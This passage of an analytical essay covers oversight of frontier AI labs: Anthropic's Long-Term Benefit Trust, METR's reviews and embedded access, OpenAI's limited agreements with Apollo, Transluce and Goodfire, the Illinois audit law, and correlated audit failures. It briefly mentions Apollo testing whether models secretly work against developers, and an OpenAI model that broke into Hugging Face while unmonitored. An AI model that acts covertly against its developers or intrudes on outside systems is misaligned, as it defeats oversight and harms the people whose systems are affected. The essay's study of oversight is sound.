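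Christiano's appointment partly answers the objection that a lay board can't settle a dispute between its chief executive and its safety officer, because he can read the test results himself. It does less to address the problem of hidden evidence. An expert may ask better questions about a misleading summary, but only if they know there is something to ask about. The public also loses some of Christiano's government work, because he has withdrawn from all model evaluations in that job, as well as from matters concerning OpenAI.

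### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to elect some of its directors, and eventually a majority. The trustees own no stock in the company and choose their own successors. Paul Christiano was one of the first trustees and left in 2024 when he joined the government.

The Trust's main power is to choose directors, which takes effect slowly. Trustees can pick people who care about safety, and those directors can question or replace the chief executive, but the Trust has no stated power to halt a particular release. Anthropic also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, according to its 2023 description. If that provision survived the flotation of November 2026, the trustees' independence depends partly on whether new investors are willing to leave the arrangement in place.

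In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trustees the power to send its risk reports, which set out the dangers of the models it has deployed, for outside review. Anthropic still proposes the reviewers, but the trustees can veto them. In the collusion model, this veto makes it harder for executives to pick an outsider who will favour them in return.

An outside review of one of these reports shows what the trustees could obtain. In May, METR (2026) published its review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model might automate AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so it published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated the changes, with an appendix on how the two differed. Readers could therefore compare METR's opinion before and after it accounted for those changes.

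The reviews of two sections of the August report, which are on METR's list of publications, came out on 20 October and 5 November. By then customers had been using the model for about three months. Reviews this slow can improve the next report, but they come too late to help trustees judge whether to worry about a model in the week it goes on sale.

### Outsiders with a desk inside the company

Embedded assessors could be faster because they watch the work as it happens. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to admit them, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* in The Indian Express. Both companies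 disputed parts of that account. Anthropic said its established reviewers controlled their own conclusions, and OpenAI said it did not seek approval over full reports.

The companies' worry about leaks is reasonable, because an assessor who has seen one developer's training methods could take them to a rival. METR disclosed two security incidents in August, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believed the attackers had reached nothing sensitive. But the facts a company most wants to protect, such as how it trained a model, may also be the ones that show whether the model is dangerous. One measure under discussion would bar assessors from working at two developers at once. This would reduce leaks but make each assessor more dependent on a single company.

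Anthropic announced the terms of outside evaluator METR's access on 15 October. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it hides. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

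Developers could also influence an outside assessor through money. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, so it could keep operating without a developer's goodwill, although it would lose access to that developer's models.

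Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in those businesses trusting the models. Anthropic acknowledged the difficulty, and Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reported that the company thought pooled or government funding would be better. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate.

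A field experiment supports pooled funding. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and their factories cut pollution. The experiment combined all these changes, so it can't show how much the funding contributed. The repeat measurements closely resemble Kofman and Lawarrée's occasional outside auditor, though they are easier to do for smoke than for the chance that a model escapes control.

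OpenAI gives assessors narrower terms than METR has at Anthropic. It signed agreements with four assessors in mid-November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

| Assessor | What it examines | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
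| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run, where METR had proposed a broad survey |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of tests that OpenAI runs after training | Lasts six weeks, and can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions limit its conclusions and say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

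A refusal to confirm a statement is informative only if OpenAI refuses some kinds of statements more often than others. Suppose it declined to confirm 60% of damaging statements and 15% of harmless ones. The odds that a statement was damaging would then be four times as high after a refusal as before it. If OpenAI declined to confirm 60% of both kinds, a refusal would be uninformative. Apollo could help readers by publishing how many confirmations it requested and how many it received.

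Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, welcomed the agreements because the partners were credible and OpenAI had signed voluntarily. But he argued that they clearly fell short of the employee-like access Altman had pledged. The projects are short, the assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. He also pointed out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. The three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed in October also saw the terms as a retreat.

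The limits on Apollo's conversations with OpenAI employees may matter most. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That rule exposes the employees most likely to know about a hidden fault, because an engineer who thinks a safety officer has buried a finding could not discuss it with Apollo without the company knowing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

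Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful of the four. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thought its role looked a lot like contract work. The work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that helps researchers debug a training run is doing second-line work, and someone else should judge the result.

None of these assessors can stop a release at either company. They can warn staff, inform the board if the company's rules allow it, and publish their findings. Publication is a strong threat to a company that depends on investors and regulators, provided the report appears while the release decision still matters.

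### Compulsory audits in Illinois

The companies choose their assessors and could end these arrangements. But an Illinois law signed in July 2026, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. It is the first American state law to do so.

A developer that must be audited could still look for a lenient auditor. Accounting had this problem. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, critics blamed its auditor's consulting fees, which were larger than its audit fees. Congress then barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit, and required a committee of each company's independent directors to hire the auditor. Illinois's audits will be more useful if developers follow both rules, whether or not the law requires it. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee would be the natural body to hire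 the auditor.

Yearly external audits have the same weakness as yearly internal ones, because a developer may release three or four major models between them. They are best suited to checking compliance, including whether the company followed its own safety framework. Mowshowitz found that OpenAI's agreements lacked this kind of check.

### When every check relies on the same records

Several checks can fail together. Suppose internal auditors, a board committee and an outside assessor each miss 40% of the faults that the company has recorded. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss the same recorded fault about 6% of the time. But if they all rely on the company's records, and one fault in five is never recorded, all three will miss about 25% of faults. A fault could easily go unrecorded, since OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face.

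Assessors and safety committee members who come from the same small community of researchers may also overlook the same things. METR, which is examining OpenAI's largest training run, was part of Christiano's Alignment Research Center until late 2023, and Christiano is the newest member of OpenAI's safety committee. This connection is not evidence of collusion, and few other people have the skills for the work.

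Schuett recommended that a company's checkers coordinate by sharing terms, thresholds and, where appropriate, a single report. Directors who receive many separate reports tire of them and may still miss problems that none of them covers. Coordination saves time, but shared terms and thresholds also lead checkers to ignore the same things. A company could have them share a schedule and terms while each collects some evidence independently. For example, the board committee could choose one closed case at random each quarter and have an auditor trace it from the raw logs to the summary the safety officer signed.
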